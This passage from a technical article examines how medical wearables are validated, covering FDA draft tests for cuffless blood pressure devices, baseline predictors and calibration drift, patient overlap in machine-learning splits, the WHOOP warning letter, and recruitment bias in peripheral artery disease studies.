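Only 35 of the studies reported skin colour on the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts people into six types by how easily they burn and tan. Nineteen of those, with 876 participants, gave enough detail to estimate how many people were of each type. In the median study, 0% of participants were type V and 0% were type VI, the two darkest types. Among the six studies of oxygen saturation with usable figures, the medians were 1% and 0%.

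These medians come from only 19 of the 186 studies, and some of the 19 did include people with dark skin. In a quarter of them, type V made up 9% or more of the participants. Schipper and colleagues estimated many of the shares from a reported mean and standard deviation, assuming a bell curve, and think this probably overstated the number of people with dark skin. The studies that did not report skin colour could have been more diverse, but researchers who recruit for diversity have good reason to mention it. None of the 186 studies excluded people by skin colour. The share of studies reporting skin colour rose from 4% in 2019 to 38% in 2025, though the review found no clear trend in who takes part.

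Many of the studies of oxygen saturation also used a finger oximeter as the reference, so a watch with the same error on dark skin would appear accurate. Recruiting more people with dark skin would not expose that error, so Schipper and colleagues recommend comparing wearables with arterial blood measurements instead.

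## Testing cuffless blood pressure devices

Many of the watches and bands that estimate blood oxygen also estimate blood pressure, often with the same light sensor. Pressure is harder to estimate because it does not change the colour of haemoglobin, as oxygen does. The sensor tracks how much blood is in the skin at each moment, and the device has to infer pressure from that. A cuff measures pressure more directly, because it squeezes the artery with a known pressure.

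### From a pulse to a pressure

The older cuffless method relies on timing. Each heartbeat sends a wave along the arteries, and the wave travels faster when the artery walls are stiffer. Higher pressure stretches the walls and stiffens them, so a faster wave suggests a higher pressure. A device can record the heart's electrical signal with an electrocardiogram (ECG), detect the pulse when it reaches a finger, and measure the delay. If stiffness rises exponentially with pressure, as a common model assumes, then

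P = P₀ + (2/ζ) × ln(T₀/T)

T is the pulse's current travel time, T₀ is its travel time when a cuff showed the pressure P₀, and ζ is a constant of about 0.017 per mmHg. If the pulse took 100 milliseconds when the cuff showed 120 mmHg and takes 92 milliseconds now, the formula gives 130 mmHg.

Most of these devices need a cuff reading first because arteries differ from person to person. In someone with stiffer arteries, the pulse might take 67 milliseconds at the same 120 mmHg, and a device using the first person's T₀ and P₀ would show 167 mmHg. Taking a cuff reading from each user, which makers call calibration or initialization, gives the device that user's own starting values.

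The delay also includes the time the heart takes to build up pressure before the aortic valve opens. Posture, exercise and some drugs change that interval, and a change of 8 milliseconds affects the device's reading as much as a 10 mmHg change in blood pressure.

Newer watches and rings often omit the ECG and use a machine-learning model to estimate blood pressure from the shape of the wave in the light signal. That shape changes with pressure, but also with cold hands, a tight strap or the height of the arm. Raising a wrist by 10 cm lowers the pressure inside it by about 8 mmHg, while the pressure at the heart stays the same.

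Mehta, Kwatra and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Challenges of Blood Pressure Estimation via Photoplethysmogram*, tested how much information about blood pressure the light signal contains. They found that very similar pulse waves went with clearly different blood pressures in 33.2% of cases. The equivalent figure for heart rate, which the same signal measures well, was 0.75%. However much data a model trains on, it cannot tell two identical waves apart without other information about the person.

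Cuffless blood pressure devices are most commonly calibrated with a cuff reading, but some ask for age, weight and height instead. *FDA Clears First Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Ring* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the FDA has cleared a ring that needs neither a cuff nor manual calibration.

### Three tests, judged separately

The FDA issued draft guidance on cuffless blood pressure devices on 23 January 2026. It has not finalised the guidance, but it states on its website that the recommendations "reflect current review practices", so a maker who ignores them because they are only a draft is taking a risk. The draft covers devices that give a systolic, diastolic or mean pressure, except monitors for newborns in intensive care.

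Researchers can test a cuffless blood pressure device in three ways. In the static test, they compare its readings with a reference measurement shortly after setup. The stability test repeats the comparison later, up to the end of the period for which the maker claims accuracy. For a device labelled accurate for 28 days, the FDA suggests testing on day 1, around day 14 and on day 28, at varying times of day because blood pressure follows a daily rhythm. The change test checks whether the device is still accurate after the user's blood pressure has changed from its starting value.

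Which tests a device needs depends on what it knows about the user:

| Starting information | Static | Stability | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuff reading, or memory of an earlier state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Age, weight, height or similar details only | Yes | No | Yes |
| None | Yes | No | No |

In the change test, a large change is at least 15 mmHg in systolic pressure or 10 mmHg in diastolic pressure, the lowest pressure between beats. At least 30% of the measurements should be large increases and at least 30% large decreases. According to the draft, natural changes can be more representative than changes induced in a laboratory, but are harder to obtain on schedule.

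Researchers should analyse each test separately, because in pooled results many easy measurements from the static test could hide failures in the change test. The standard position is sitting at rest, but a maker that claims accuracy during sleep, walking or exercise may have to test those conditions too.

For devices that take occasional readings, the draft recommends a manual cuff and trained observers as the reference, following the international standard ISO 81060-2. For devices that take continuous readings, it recommends a line inside an artery, following ISO 81060-3.

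### Who takes part

A device for adults aged 21 to 50 should be tested on at least 85 people in that age range, with at least 30% women and at least 30% men. Each special population in the intended use generally adds at least 85 more people. The draft's examples are people over 50, children of any age group, people with irregular heartbeats, people taking drugs that act on the blood vessels, and pregnant women. At least 20% of the over-50s should be in the oldest decade of age that the maker wants to cover. A device for adults up to 80, including those with irregular heartbeats, would therefore need about 255 participants, and it would have to pass separately in each of the three groups.

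The draft uses the same Monk skin tone quotas as the FDA's oximeter draft, with at least 25% of participants in each of the three bands. It also lists body mass index, heart rate, height and weight among the traits that could affect accuracy, along with any personal detail the device uses for calibration.

Under the draft, makers should describe the data and methods they used to train and tune any machine learning model. Devices that use machine learning may need studies with more participants and further kinds of evaluation, but the draft does not specify how many or which kinds. It strongly recommends that makers of any new cuffless device ask the agency for feedback before they start their studies.

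### Two limits on the error

Each group must meet two criteria in each applicable test. The first requires a mean error within 5 mmHg of zero and a standard deviation (SD) of errors below 8 mmHg. An unbiased device that just meets the SD limit has limits of agreement of about −16 to 16 mmHg.

The second criterion comes from ISO 81060-2, which applies it to each person's average error, normally over three pairs of readings. The standard regards an average error of up to 10 mmHg as tolerable and wants at least 85% of people to be within it. If the mean of these average errors is m, their SD is s and they follow a bell curve, the condition is

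Φ( (10 − m)/s ) − Φ( (−10 − m)/s ) ≥ 0.85

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The larger the mean error, the smaller the SD has to be:

| Mean error (mmHg) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest SD of people's average errors (mmHg) | 6.95 | 6.65 | 5.64 | 4.8 |

A device with a mean error of 4 mmHg and an SD of 6 mmHg would meet the first criterion but fail the second. Without the second criterion, a device could pass with a mean error of 5 mmHg and an SD of 8 mmHg, the limits set by the first, and more than a quarter of its readings would be off by more than 10 mmHg.

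The criteria apply to the measured figures, whereas the oximeter draft applies its criteria to the end of a confidence interval. With 85 people, an estimated SD of about 8 mmHg has a standard error of about 0.6 mmHg if each person's readings are nearly alike. A device with a true SD of 8.5 would then have a measured SD below 8 in about one study in five.

### A device that only repeats the cuff reading

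A baseline predictor is a rule that ignores the sensor, and a device has to beat it to show that the sensor adds anything. The simplest is a display stuck on a single number. A display like this fails the static test because ISO 81060-2 requires a spread of pressures. At least 5% of the reference systolic readings must be 100 mmHg or lower, at least 20% must be 140 or higher, and at least 5% must be 160 or higher. Even if the display showed the best possible number, 136, its errors would have an SD of at least 9.8 mmHg.

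A device that starts from a cuff reading has a much stronger baseline to beat, which is repeating that reading. The static test takes place minutes after setup, when the user's pressure has hardly changed, so the baseline is nearly right for everyone, whether their pressure is 95 mmHg or 165. Testing people with a wide range of pressures does not make the baseline easier to beat, because the cuff reading already reflects those differences.

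The rule may pass the stability test too, so a maker could use this evidence to sell a wristband with a sensor that doesn't work. Suppose that, over a month, each person's systolic pressure varies around the cuff reading with an SD of 7 mmHg and no overall trend. The rule's error is that variation, so its mean error is 0 and its SD is 7 mmHg, below the limit of 8. Averaging three readings per person removes some of the momentary variation. If momentary variation makes up a quarter of the variance, the SD of the average errors is 6.4 mmHg, and the rule meets the second criterion as well.

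In the change test, 30% of the readings have risen by at least 15 mmHg and 30% have fallen by at least 15. The rule misses all of these changes. In the most favourable case, the changes are exactly 15 and the other 40% of readings have not moved, so the error has

SD = √( 0.3 × 15² + 0.3 × 15² + 0.4 × 0² ) = √135 = 11.6

and the rule fails. Larger changes only make this worse.

The diastolic requirement is weaker. With changes of exactly 10 mmHg, the same calculation gives an SD of √60, or 7.7 mmHg, so a rule whose reading never changes could meet the first criterion for diastolic pressure. It would fail the second if each person's readings all changed in the same direction, because 7.7 exceeds 6.95. In practice some changes will be larger than 10 mmHg, which pushes the SD above 8, so the rule would fail the first criterion too.

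A device can pass the change test without following pressure closely. The table compares the SD of the systolic errors for the rule that repeats the cuff reading and for a hypothetical device that shows half of every change in pressure and adds a random error with an SD of 5. It assumes that pressure varies with an SD of 4 in the static test and 7 in the stability test, and that the change test uses the smallest changes allowed.

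| | Repeats the cuff reading | Shows half of each change |
|---|---|---|
| Static test | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| Stability test | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Change test | 11.6 | 7.7 |

The second device passes all three tests, although it displays only half of any change in blood pressure. If a new drug lowered a patient's pressure from 160 to 130 mmHg, the device would show 145, and the doctor might raise the dose. A regression of the displayed change on the true change would reveal the error with a slope of 0.5, but the draft's acceptance criteria do not include this regression.

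### Microsoft's Aurora project

*A Comparison of Wearable Tonometry, Photoplethysmography, and Electrocardiography* (Mieloszyk et al., 2022) describes the largest early comparison with baselines, which Microsoft researchers ran with 1,125 people aged 21 to 85. Participants wore an ECG, a light sensor and a tonometer, which is a pressure sensor held against the artery at the wrist. Staff measured their blood pressure with a cuff in the laboratory, and some participants also wore a cuff for 24 hours of ordinary life. The team then compared models that used the sensor data with baselines that did not.

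The tonometer did best and beat the baselines, but its systolic errors in the laboratory still had an SD of 9.8 mmHg. Light sensors and ECGs, which most watches contain, did worse. Mukkamala and colleagues (2023) reviewed the study in *The Microsoft Research Aurora Project* and called the overall results "clear-cut negative".

For younger participants, the tonometer's SD was 7.8, which would meet the FDA's first criterion. A maker that tested only people under 50 could therefore have reported a pass, even though the sensor failed across all participants. This supports the FDA's request for a separate group of 85 people over 50, the age group in which high blood pressure is most common.

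Aurora's models were fairly simple by present standards, so their negative result does not rule out better ones. But in their August 2025 guideline on high blood pressure, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology advise against relying on cuffless devices such as smartwatches until they become more precise and reliable. Both organisations encourage people to measure their own pressure at home with a cuff.

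### How a calibration ages

The link between pulse and pressure that a device learns on day 1 weakens over time, because the user may put the band on a little higher or tighter, the weather may turn cold, or a new drug may relax the small arteries and change the pulse wave.

Suppose a device's random error has an SD of 5 mmHg and its calibration wanders a little every day, in steps with an SD of 1.2 that are independent of each other. The variances add, so after t days the error has

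SD = √( 25 + 1.44 t )

The SD is 5.1 on day 1, 6.7 on day 14 and 8.1 on day 28. The device fails on day 28, so its maker would have to label it for a shorter period, such as two weeks. If the maker had pooled the three days, the SD would have been 6.8 and the 28-day label would have looked justified.

Any error in the cuff reading used for calibration carries over into every later reading until the next calibration. Suppose this error has an SD of 6 mmHg, perhaps because the user was nervous or had just climbed the stairs, and the device adds a random error with an SD of 5 mmHg to each reading. Averaging 100 readings reduces the SD of the random error to 0.5 mmHg but leaves the calibration error unchanged, so thousands of readings a month make the average look more accurate than it is. Calibrating with the mean of three cuff readings reduces the SD of the calibration error to about 3.5 mmHg,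 provided that the three readings' errors are independent.

Researchers compare the device with a new reference reading on each test day, so the stability test covers both problems, but only for the people and conditions in the study. Participants who know they are in a trial may wear the band more carefully than buyers do.

### The same patients in training and test data

Most machine-learning research in this field uses public recordings from hospitals, because patients in intensive care and surgery often have an arterial line, which provides a reference blood pressure for every heartbeat. One patient can contribute thousands of short recordings, so it is especially important to split the training and test data by patient.

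A rough calculation shows how much testing a model on patients from its training data could understate its error. Suppose systolic pressure varies with an SD of 17 mmHg between patients and 9 mmHg within one patient's stay. A model that only identifies each patient from their waveform and predicts that patient's average has an error with an SD of 9 mmHg and a mean absolute error of about 7 mmHg. For new patients, it can only predict the overall average, and its mean absolute error rises to about 15 mmHg.

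Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff (2025), in *Generalizable deep learning for photoplethysmography-based blood pressure estimation*, measured the effect. They trained five neural networks on a large public set of recordings from intensive care and surgery, and tested them on patients whose other recordings were in the training data, on new patients, and on data from elsewhere. These are the mean absolute errors of the best network, in mmHg:

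| | Patients also in training | New patients, same data set | Other data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic | 9.4 | 14.0 | 15.0 to 25.1 |
| Diastolic | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.0 to 10.4 |

If the errors follow a bell curve, a mean absolute error of 14.0 mmHg corresponds to an SD of about 17.5 mmHg, more than twice the FDA's limit. A mean absolute error of 9.4 mmHg corresponds to an SD of nearly 12 mmHg, which is also above the limit.

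The study treats the first column as a form of calibration. Training and testing on the same people is legitimate if the finished device also trains on each user before measuring them. The test should then resemble how the device will be used, so developers should train on the start of each person's data, test on later recordings, and compare the network with a rule that repeats each person's average. In intensive care, this calibration largely defeats its purpose, because someone would first have to insert the arterial line that the device is supposed to replace.

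### An intensive care system from Johns Hopkins

In August 2026, Harris and colleagues at Johns Hopkins Hospital reported on a system that estimates the whole arterial pressure wave from a chest ECG and a finger light sensor (*Non-invasive arterial blood pressure waveform generation in critically ill patients*). Its average error was 6.21 mmHg for systolic pressure, 3.41 mmHg for diastolic pressure and 6.42 mmHg for the whole wave. *Wearables, AI closely track arterial BP in ICU* (epocrates, 2026) summarises the results.

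If these are mean absolute errors, and the errors are unbiased and follow a bell curve, the systolic SD is about 7.8, just under the FDA's limit of 8. Such data usually contain more extreme errors than a bell curve would. With a double exponential distribution, which has fatter tails, the SD would be 8.8 and the system would fail. The diastolic SD would be 4.3 to 4.8, which passes either way.

Every patient had a line in an artery, which is the right reference for a continuous device. The team enrolled 66 people from three units, but only 28 supplied usable data, well short of the 85 that the FDA recommends for a group. Many intensive care patients also receive drugs that act on the blood vessels, and the draft treats such patients as a special population. The 15,489 recordings last only five seconds each, so they total about 21.5 hours, or an average of 46 minutes per patient.

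The researchers counted only recordings that passed quality filters, so they call their figures an upper limit on performance. The excluded recordings probably matter out of proportion to their number. Patients who move or have a weak pulse in the finger produce poor signals, and a weak pulse is common in shock, when staff most need to know the blood pressure.

The model accounted for about 73% of the variation in the catheter signal. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because much of the variation comes from the rise and fall of arterial pressure with each heartbeat. For example, a pressure that rises and falls evenly between 70 and 120 mmHg has a variance of 50²/12, or 208. If the average level also varies between patients and over time, with an SD of 8 mmHg, that adds 64. A program that produced the same 70-to-120 pulse for every patient, in time with the heartbeat, would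 then account for 208/272, or 76%, of the variation without estimating anyone's pressure. With an SD of 12 mmHg in the average level, it would account for 59%.

Epocrates notes that the system performed almost as well as one that used the hospital's own bedside signals, and takes this as a sign that the algorithm, not the sensors, limits accuracy. But both sets of signals may contain too little information about pressure, in which case a better algorithm would not help much. Mehta and colleagues' finding that similar waves can occur at different pressures makes this quite plausible.

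Unlike most commercial devices, the system gives a range with each estimate, so a nurse can see when the number is unreliable. The researchers have not yet established whether it detects dangerous rises and falls in blood pressure, which is the intensive care version of the change test. They are now testing it in a larger group and plan to include the full range of conditions on the unit.

### A sensor that measures the artery's width

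Another approach is to measure the artery itself. ICT&health's *Tiny sensor advances cuffless blood pressure monitoring* (2026) describes a miniature sensor from the Technion, an Israeli university. Short pulses of light generate ultrasound waves in an artery, and the sensor, called SPADE, uses them to measure the artery's diameter and how it changes with each heartbeat. Software then calculates the pressure by combining these measurements with an AI-based model of the artery.

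Measuring an artery's width addresses a weakness of light sensors, which show only relative changes in blood volume. Researchers can check a width in millimetres against an ultrasound scanner or a rubber tube of known size. But a stiff artery and a soft one can have the same width at quite different pressures, so the model also has to estimate the stiffness of the wall, which differs between people and changes with age and drugs.

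A tube phantom could therefore support the claim about diameter but provide almost no support for the claim about pressure, because the builder chooses the tube's stiffness and knows it. Supporting the pressure claim requires the static test in people with a wide range of pressures and ages, and also the change test if the model uses a cuff reading or personal details to find the stiffness. ICT&health describes the technology as experimental and says it needs further validation before routine clinical use.

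### What the three tests leave open

A device can do well on the change test in the laboratory by tracking heart rate instead of blood pressure. Exercise is the quickest way to raise a volunteer's pressure, but it also raises heart rate, which any light sensor measures easily. For example, a device could start from the cuff reading and add 0.6 mmHg for every extra heartbeat per minute. If cycling raises a volunteer's heart rate from 70 to 110 and systolic pressure from 120 to 145 mmHg, this device shows 144. It also follows falls in pressure if the maker calibrates it during exercise for some volunteers and then tests them at rest.

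A drug that widens the arteries can lower pressure by 15 mmHg with hardly any change in heart rate, and the heart-rate rule would not detect the drop. Developers could deal with this by using several methods that affect heart rate differently, such as cycling, a sustained handgrip and a change of medication, and by reporting how the rule performs on the same data. The draft recommends neither, although it does call for makers to consider natural changes and discuss them with the agency.

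Devices that need no starting information have to pass only the static test, which compares different people and gives little evidence of whether a device can follow one person over time. A model might estimate pressure partly from signs of age in the wave, such as stiff arteries, which do not change when a patient starts treatment. To pass in a group whose pressures have an SD of 18, the model would have to explain about 80% of the variance, which is hard from age alone. It would have to explain only a third in a group with an SD of 9.8, the smallest spread that ISO 81060-2 allows. Requiring the change test would be sensible for any device that doctors will use to adjust treatment, however it is calibrated.

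### The warning letter to WHOOP

None of these tests applies to products the FDA does not treat as medical devices. The agency has changed its view of which products those are within a year.

WHOOP sells a fitness band whose Blood Pressure Insights feature gives a daily estimate of systolic and diastolic pressure as a range and a midpoint. In its *Warning Letter* (2025), sent in July, the FDA told the company that it was selling an unauthorised medical device. WHOOP had argued that the feature was wellness software, which US law excludes from the definition of a device. The FDA answered that a blood pressure estimate is inherently linked to diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the maker's disclaimers. It added that the feature showed its result on a green, yellow and orange gauge, and that some people were already using it to monitor their hypertension.

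The letter also argued that wrong estimates can do harm. Somebody with hypertension who sees falsely low readings may feel reassured. If a doctor then measures a high pressure, doctor and patient may both put it down to nerves in the surgery (white coat hypertension), and treatment may come late or not at all. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms that would reveal the mistake, and untreated it can lead to strokes, heart attacks and kidney failure.

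On 6 January 2026, the FDA issued the general wellness policy that also covers glucose estimates. Covington's *FDA issues revised guidance on general wellness products* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says that the policy departs from the agency's 2025 position. One of the policy's new examples is a wrist-worn product for activity and recovery that shows sleep, pulse rate and blood pressure. Roberts and Deoras (2026) explained in *Refresh on General Wellness*, presented at an online meeting for industry, that the agency counts such a product as low-risk if it meets the policy's conditions.

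The FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026) ended the WHOOP case in June 2026. It cited the company's changes to the feature and its labelling, as well as the new policy, and said the agency did not intend to enforce the device rules against the modified version.

If a maker offers a band for managing hypertension, the FDA expects static, stability and change tests in at least 85 people per group, but it does not intend to review the same band if the maker offers it for sleep and recovery. Roberts and Deoras list other obligations that the agency will not check for wellness products, including good manufacturing practice and reporting injuries and malfunctions. Without those reports, the agency is less likely to find out if the readings mislead people.

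FDA staff at the same meeting encouraged makers to publish their validation results and to consider relevant guidance and standards, which could include the cuffless draft. They said the agency may ask for a summary if the results are not public. Because there are no specific requirements, a maker could validate a band with a static test on healthy volunteers minutes after a cuff reading. A device that simply repeated the earlier cuff reading would pass this test.

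Makers welcomed the change. Will Ahmed, WHOOP's chief executive, called the end of the case "a major development" and said that people should have access to safe, science-backed wellness information, according to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*. *New FDA guidance*, from the fitness-ring maker Oura, describes the new line on blood pressure as perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* describes the update as partly clarifying the rules for wearables, which had become less clear as the technology advanced.

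Many adults with high blood pressure do not know that they have it, and a band that prompts some of them to buy a cuff could do good even if its readings are rough. A light sensor also poses no physical danger. But how often a band prompts the right people depends on its accuracy. *Blood pressure tech floods the market after FDA relaxes wearables oversight*, from the health news organisation STAT, describes a "flood of unvetted blood pressure devices" since the FDA relaxed its oversight.

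The best argument against the policy is still the one the FDA made in 2025, that these products could falsely reassure users. That risk depends on what users do with a reading, and users have monitored hypertension with a product whose label tells them not to. The new policy also lets a wellness product notify users that a reading is high and that they might see a doctor, provided it names no disease and shows no clinical threshold. Users who get no notification may reasonably assume that their blood pressure is fine. For example, if a band shows only half of any difference from 120 mmHg, a wearer whose true pressure is 150 sees 135 and gets no notification if the alert is set at 140.

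## Telling patients from healthy volunteers in peripheral artery disease

Researchers can check a cuffless band's readings against a cuff, but some other sensors produce a diagnosis instead of a number. The quickest way to test one of these is to recruit known patients and healthy volunteers and see whether the sensor tells them apart. A test usually looks more accurate in this design than it will in a clinic. Two recent studies of peripheral artery disease show how much recruitment matters. One compared patients with healthy volunteers, and the other tested people whose doctors suspected they had the disease.

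### Narrowed leg arteries and the ankle-brachial index

In peripheral artery disease, fatty deposits narrow the arteries that supply the legs. More than 200 million people have it, many of them without symptoms. Others have intermittent claudication, leg pain that starts with walking and stops with rest, because the narrowed arteries cannot deliver the extra blood that working muscles need. In the most severe stage, the leg hurts even at rest and wounds do not heal.

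The usual test is the ankle-brachial index, the systolic blood pressure at the ankle divided by the pressure in the arm. A result below 0.90 counts as disease. *Comparison of Fatty Acid Binding Protein 3 and Ankle Brachial Index* divides the abnormal range into mild (0.70 to 0.90), moderate (0.40 to 0.70) and severe (below 0.40). A person with 78 mmHg at the ankle and 130 in the arm has an index of 0.60, which is moderate.

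Measuring the ankle-brachial index takes 10 to 15 minutes. *Development and validation of a digital biomarker for peripheral artery disease* (Ramsis, Fascetti and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly 70% of US primary care providers said they never used the index. It is also unreliable in people with diabetes or kidney disease, whose arteries can be too stiff for a cuff to squeeze shut. The ankle pressure then reads too high and can hide the disease. *A primer on current status and future opportunities of clinical optoacoustic imaging* mentions an earlier study in which the index missed 6 patients, 10% of those in the most severe stage.

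### A photoacoustic scan of the calf

Caranovic, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Derivation and validation of a non-invasive optoacoustic imaging biomarker*, measured oxygen in the calf muscle instead. Their scanner, at University Hospital Erlangen in Germany, fires laser pulses into the leg and records the ultrasound that haemoglobin gives off as it heats up and expands. Like a pulse oximeter, it uses different wavelengths to distinguish haemoglobin that carries oxygen (HbO₂) from haemoglobin that does not (Hb). Software then calculates

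mSO₂ = HbO₂ / (HbO₂ + Hb)

The researchers stress that this ratio is not the true oxygen saturation. They scanned each person at rest, asked them to rise repeatedly onto their toes until their calf hurt or got tired, and scanned the same spot again.

Between May and July 2022, researchers recruited 50 patients with claudication and 52 volunteers who had a normal ankle-brachial index and no leg pain, diabetes or kidney failure. In the first half of the participants, the derivation group, the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity was an mSO₂ of 0.52 after exercise. The researchers then applied this threshold unchanged to the validation group.

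| | Derivation group | Validation group |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Patients flagged | 23 of 24 (95.8%) | 25 of 26 (96.2%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 79.8% to 99.8% | 81.1% to 99.8% |
| Volunteers cleared | 27 of 27 (100%) | 24 of 25 (96.0%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 87.5% to 100% | 80.5% to 99.8% |

The paper reports the derivation results the other way round, as 100% sensitivity and 95.8% specificity. That looks like a mistake, since 95.8% is 23 out of 24 and no whole number of the 27 volunteers gives that percentage.

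Testing the threshold on new people was good practice and shows that the result does not come from fitting the threshold to one small group. But the researchers recruited the second group in the same way, at the same hospital and in the same weeks, and used the same scanner, so any flaw in the design would affect both groups equally.

### How a question about smoking would score

The two groups differed in much more than their leg arteries:

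| | Volunteers (52) | Patients (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 60.0 | 67.8 |
| Women | 58% | 32% |
| Ever smoked | 15% | 94% |
| High blood pressure | 21% | 90% |
| Diabetes | 0% | 32% |
| Coronary artery disease | 0% | 34% |
| Taking blood pressure drugs | 21% | 86% |
| Taking lipid-lowering drugs | 8% | 64% |
| Ankle-brachial index at rest | 1.12 | 0.56 |

Most of the scanner's apparent success could have been achieved without it, by asking everyone "Have you ever smoked?" Counting each yes as disease would flag 47 of the 50 patients and clear 44 of the 52 volunteers, for a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 85%. The scanner did better, with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 98% over both groups.

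Smoking is a cause of the disease, so some of this difference would exist anywhere. In the San Diego study by Ramsis and colleagues, where everyone had leg symptoms, the same question would have correctly identified 69% of the people with the disease but only 56% of those without it.

After exercise, mSO₂ fell from 0.50 to 0.41 in the patients of the derivation group and rose from 0.56 to 0.61 in the volunteers. Narrowed arteries that limit blood flow to the muscle would explain these opposite responses, so the scanner was probably not just detecting smokers. The study cannot show how much of the gap comes from the arteries and how much from age, drugs, fitness or other illness. Confounding would be a greater risk with a trained model, because it could use any difference between the groups, even which scanner produced the image.

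Caranovic and colleagues also report that mSO₂ after exercise correlated at 0.83 with the ankle-brachial index across all 102 people. Pooling two groups that differ widely on both measurements is enough to produce a high correlation. After exercise, the index averaged 1.08 in volunteers and 0.33 in patients, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.22. Given these figures and the mSO₂ averages above, which had standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.06, the correlation would be about 0.81 even if the two measurements were unrelated within each group. The reported correlation is therefore little evidence that the scanner can grade how severe the disease is.

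### People missing from a two-group study

The researchers propose the scan mainly for patients whose leg pain has no clear cause and might come from the lower back or hip. None of the volunteers had a back or hip problem, so the false alarm rate for people with one is unknown. Some of these patients might have low readings because they move less and have weaker calves. Heart failure, which limits the blood supply to the legs, could also lower the reading.

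The patients had an average index of 0.56, which is in the moderate range, and 44% had already had a procedure to restore blood flow, so their diagnosis was not in doubt. The study excluded people with pain at rest or wounds, so these were not the most severe cases.

An invented example shows the effect of the patient mix. Suppose a sensor gives each person a score with a standard deviation of 1 in every group, and flags scores of 1.5 or more:

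| | Healthy volunteers | Leg pain from another cause | Mild disease | Moderate disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Share flagged | 7% | 23% | 50% | 93% |

A sensor tested on healthy volunteers and patients with moderate peripheral artery disease would show 93% sensitivity and 93% specificity. In a clinic where half the people with the disease have a mild form, and those without it have leg pain from another cause, the same sensor would have 72% sensitivity and 77% specificity.

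### A light sensor on the toe

Ramsis and colleagues at the University of California San Diego avoided this problem by using records from 2,362 patients whom doctors had sent for testing because of leg symptoms. The patients came to two campuses of one health system between January 2020 and February 2025. About a third of them (786) had an index below 0.90, and another 430 had an index between 0.90 and 1.0.

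The researchers used four seconds of recording from a light sensor that staff had clipped to a toe during the routine test. A narrowed artery blunts the pulse, so the wave rises more slowly and spreads out. In a larger set of 2,599 patients, Fascetti, Naguib and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Physiologically Interpretable Photoplethysmography Features Associated With Peripheral Artery Disease* that the wave's shape and timing followed the severity of the disease, while its raw height did not do so reliably.

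The model worked as follows:

1. Software averaged the pulses in each recording into one representative wave and calculated 1,525 features, such as the wave's width at half its height.
2. The researchers kept the 78 features that carried the most information about the index at both campuses.
3. They trained a linear support vector machine, a model that adds up weighted features and draws a boundary between two classes.
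4. They tested it by cross-validation with ten groups of patients, as in the Shanghai glucose study. Both legs of a patient, and any repeat visits, stayed in the same group.

Across 5,237 recordings, the model using the light signal had an AUROC of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.87). A model that used only age, sex, race, ethnicity, other illnesses and smoking had an AUROC of 0.67. Adding the light signal to those factors raised it to 0.85, a large improvement.

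The AUROCs of 0.83 in San Diego and 0.95 in Erlangen are of little use for judging which sensor is better, because the San Diego model had a harder task. It had to separate people with symptoms from other people with symptoms, including hundreds close to the boundary between the two groups.

The researchers appear to have chosen the 78 features using all the patients, which lets test patients influence the model and may raise the score a little. They did not set a threshold, so the AUROC cannot be converted into a number of missed patients. The model performed similarly at the two campuses, but they did not train it at one and test it at the other.

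The reference test is the ankle-brachial index, which has known faults, and a model trained on it can reproduce them. Ramsis and colleagues excluded people with an index above 1.40, which suggests arteries too stiff to measure. Those people could benefit most from a different test.

### How much the design inflates accuracy

Researchers who study test accuracy often compare designs by the diagnostic odds ratio:

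odds ratio = [ sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity) ] × [ specificity / (1 − specificity) ]

A test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity has an odds ratio of 19 × 19, or 361. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the best-known early measurement, in which Lijmer and colleagues compared 184 studies and found that two-group designs overestimated performance threefold. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006) covered 487 studies, and those that compared severe cases with healthy people had odds ratios 4.9 times as high as the others.

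If that figure applied to the test above, its true odds ratio would be 74, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 90%. The inflation estimate is very rough, with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 37.3, so the data are compatible with no inflation or a very large one. In the same review, odds ratios were 1.5 times as high in studies that did not enroll consecutive patients, and 1.6 times as high in those that collected data retrospectively, as in San Diego.

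Accuracy studies still commonly compare known patients with healthy volunteers. *Biomarkers in Gastric Cancer*, a 2026 review, rated 8 of 17 accuracy studies at high risk of bias for how they selected people, almost entirely because they used this design. In one of them, the volunteers were hospital staff.

Including controls who were never suspected of having a disease does not always inflate a test's accuracy figures. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) pooled studies of a test that detects the genetic material of the tuberculosis bacterium. Leaving out four studies with such controls hardly changed the result, and the remaining five gave a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. Other spinal diseases do not put that bacterium's genes into a sample, so it matters less who the controls are. Low oxygen in a tired calf is a much less specific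 sign of peripheral artery disease. Five studies are also too few to rule out a moderate effect from the choice of controls, since the interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%.

### What twenty patients can show

Even with ideal recruitment, small groups leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a test detects 19 of 20 patients, for a sensitivity of 95%. The exact 95% confidence interval contains every true sensitivity p that could plausibly have produced this result. Its lower end is the value at which 19 or more detections would happen only 2.5% of the time:

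20 p¹⁹ (1 − p) + p²⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.75

The upper end is the value at which 19 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p²⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.999

The test may miss anywhere from one patient in four to one in a thousand. Detecting 190 of 200 patients would narrow the interval for sensitivity to about 91% to 98%. Adding healthy volunteers would not narrow it, because sensitivity is calculated only from patients.

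Caranovic and colleagues calculated that about 12 people per group would be enough to detect a difference between the groups' averages, which is much easier than measuring sensitivity precisely. Their validation result of 25 out of 26 is compatible with a test that misses nearly one patient in five.

### When few of the people tested are ill

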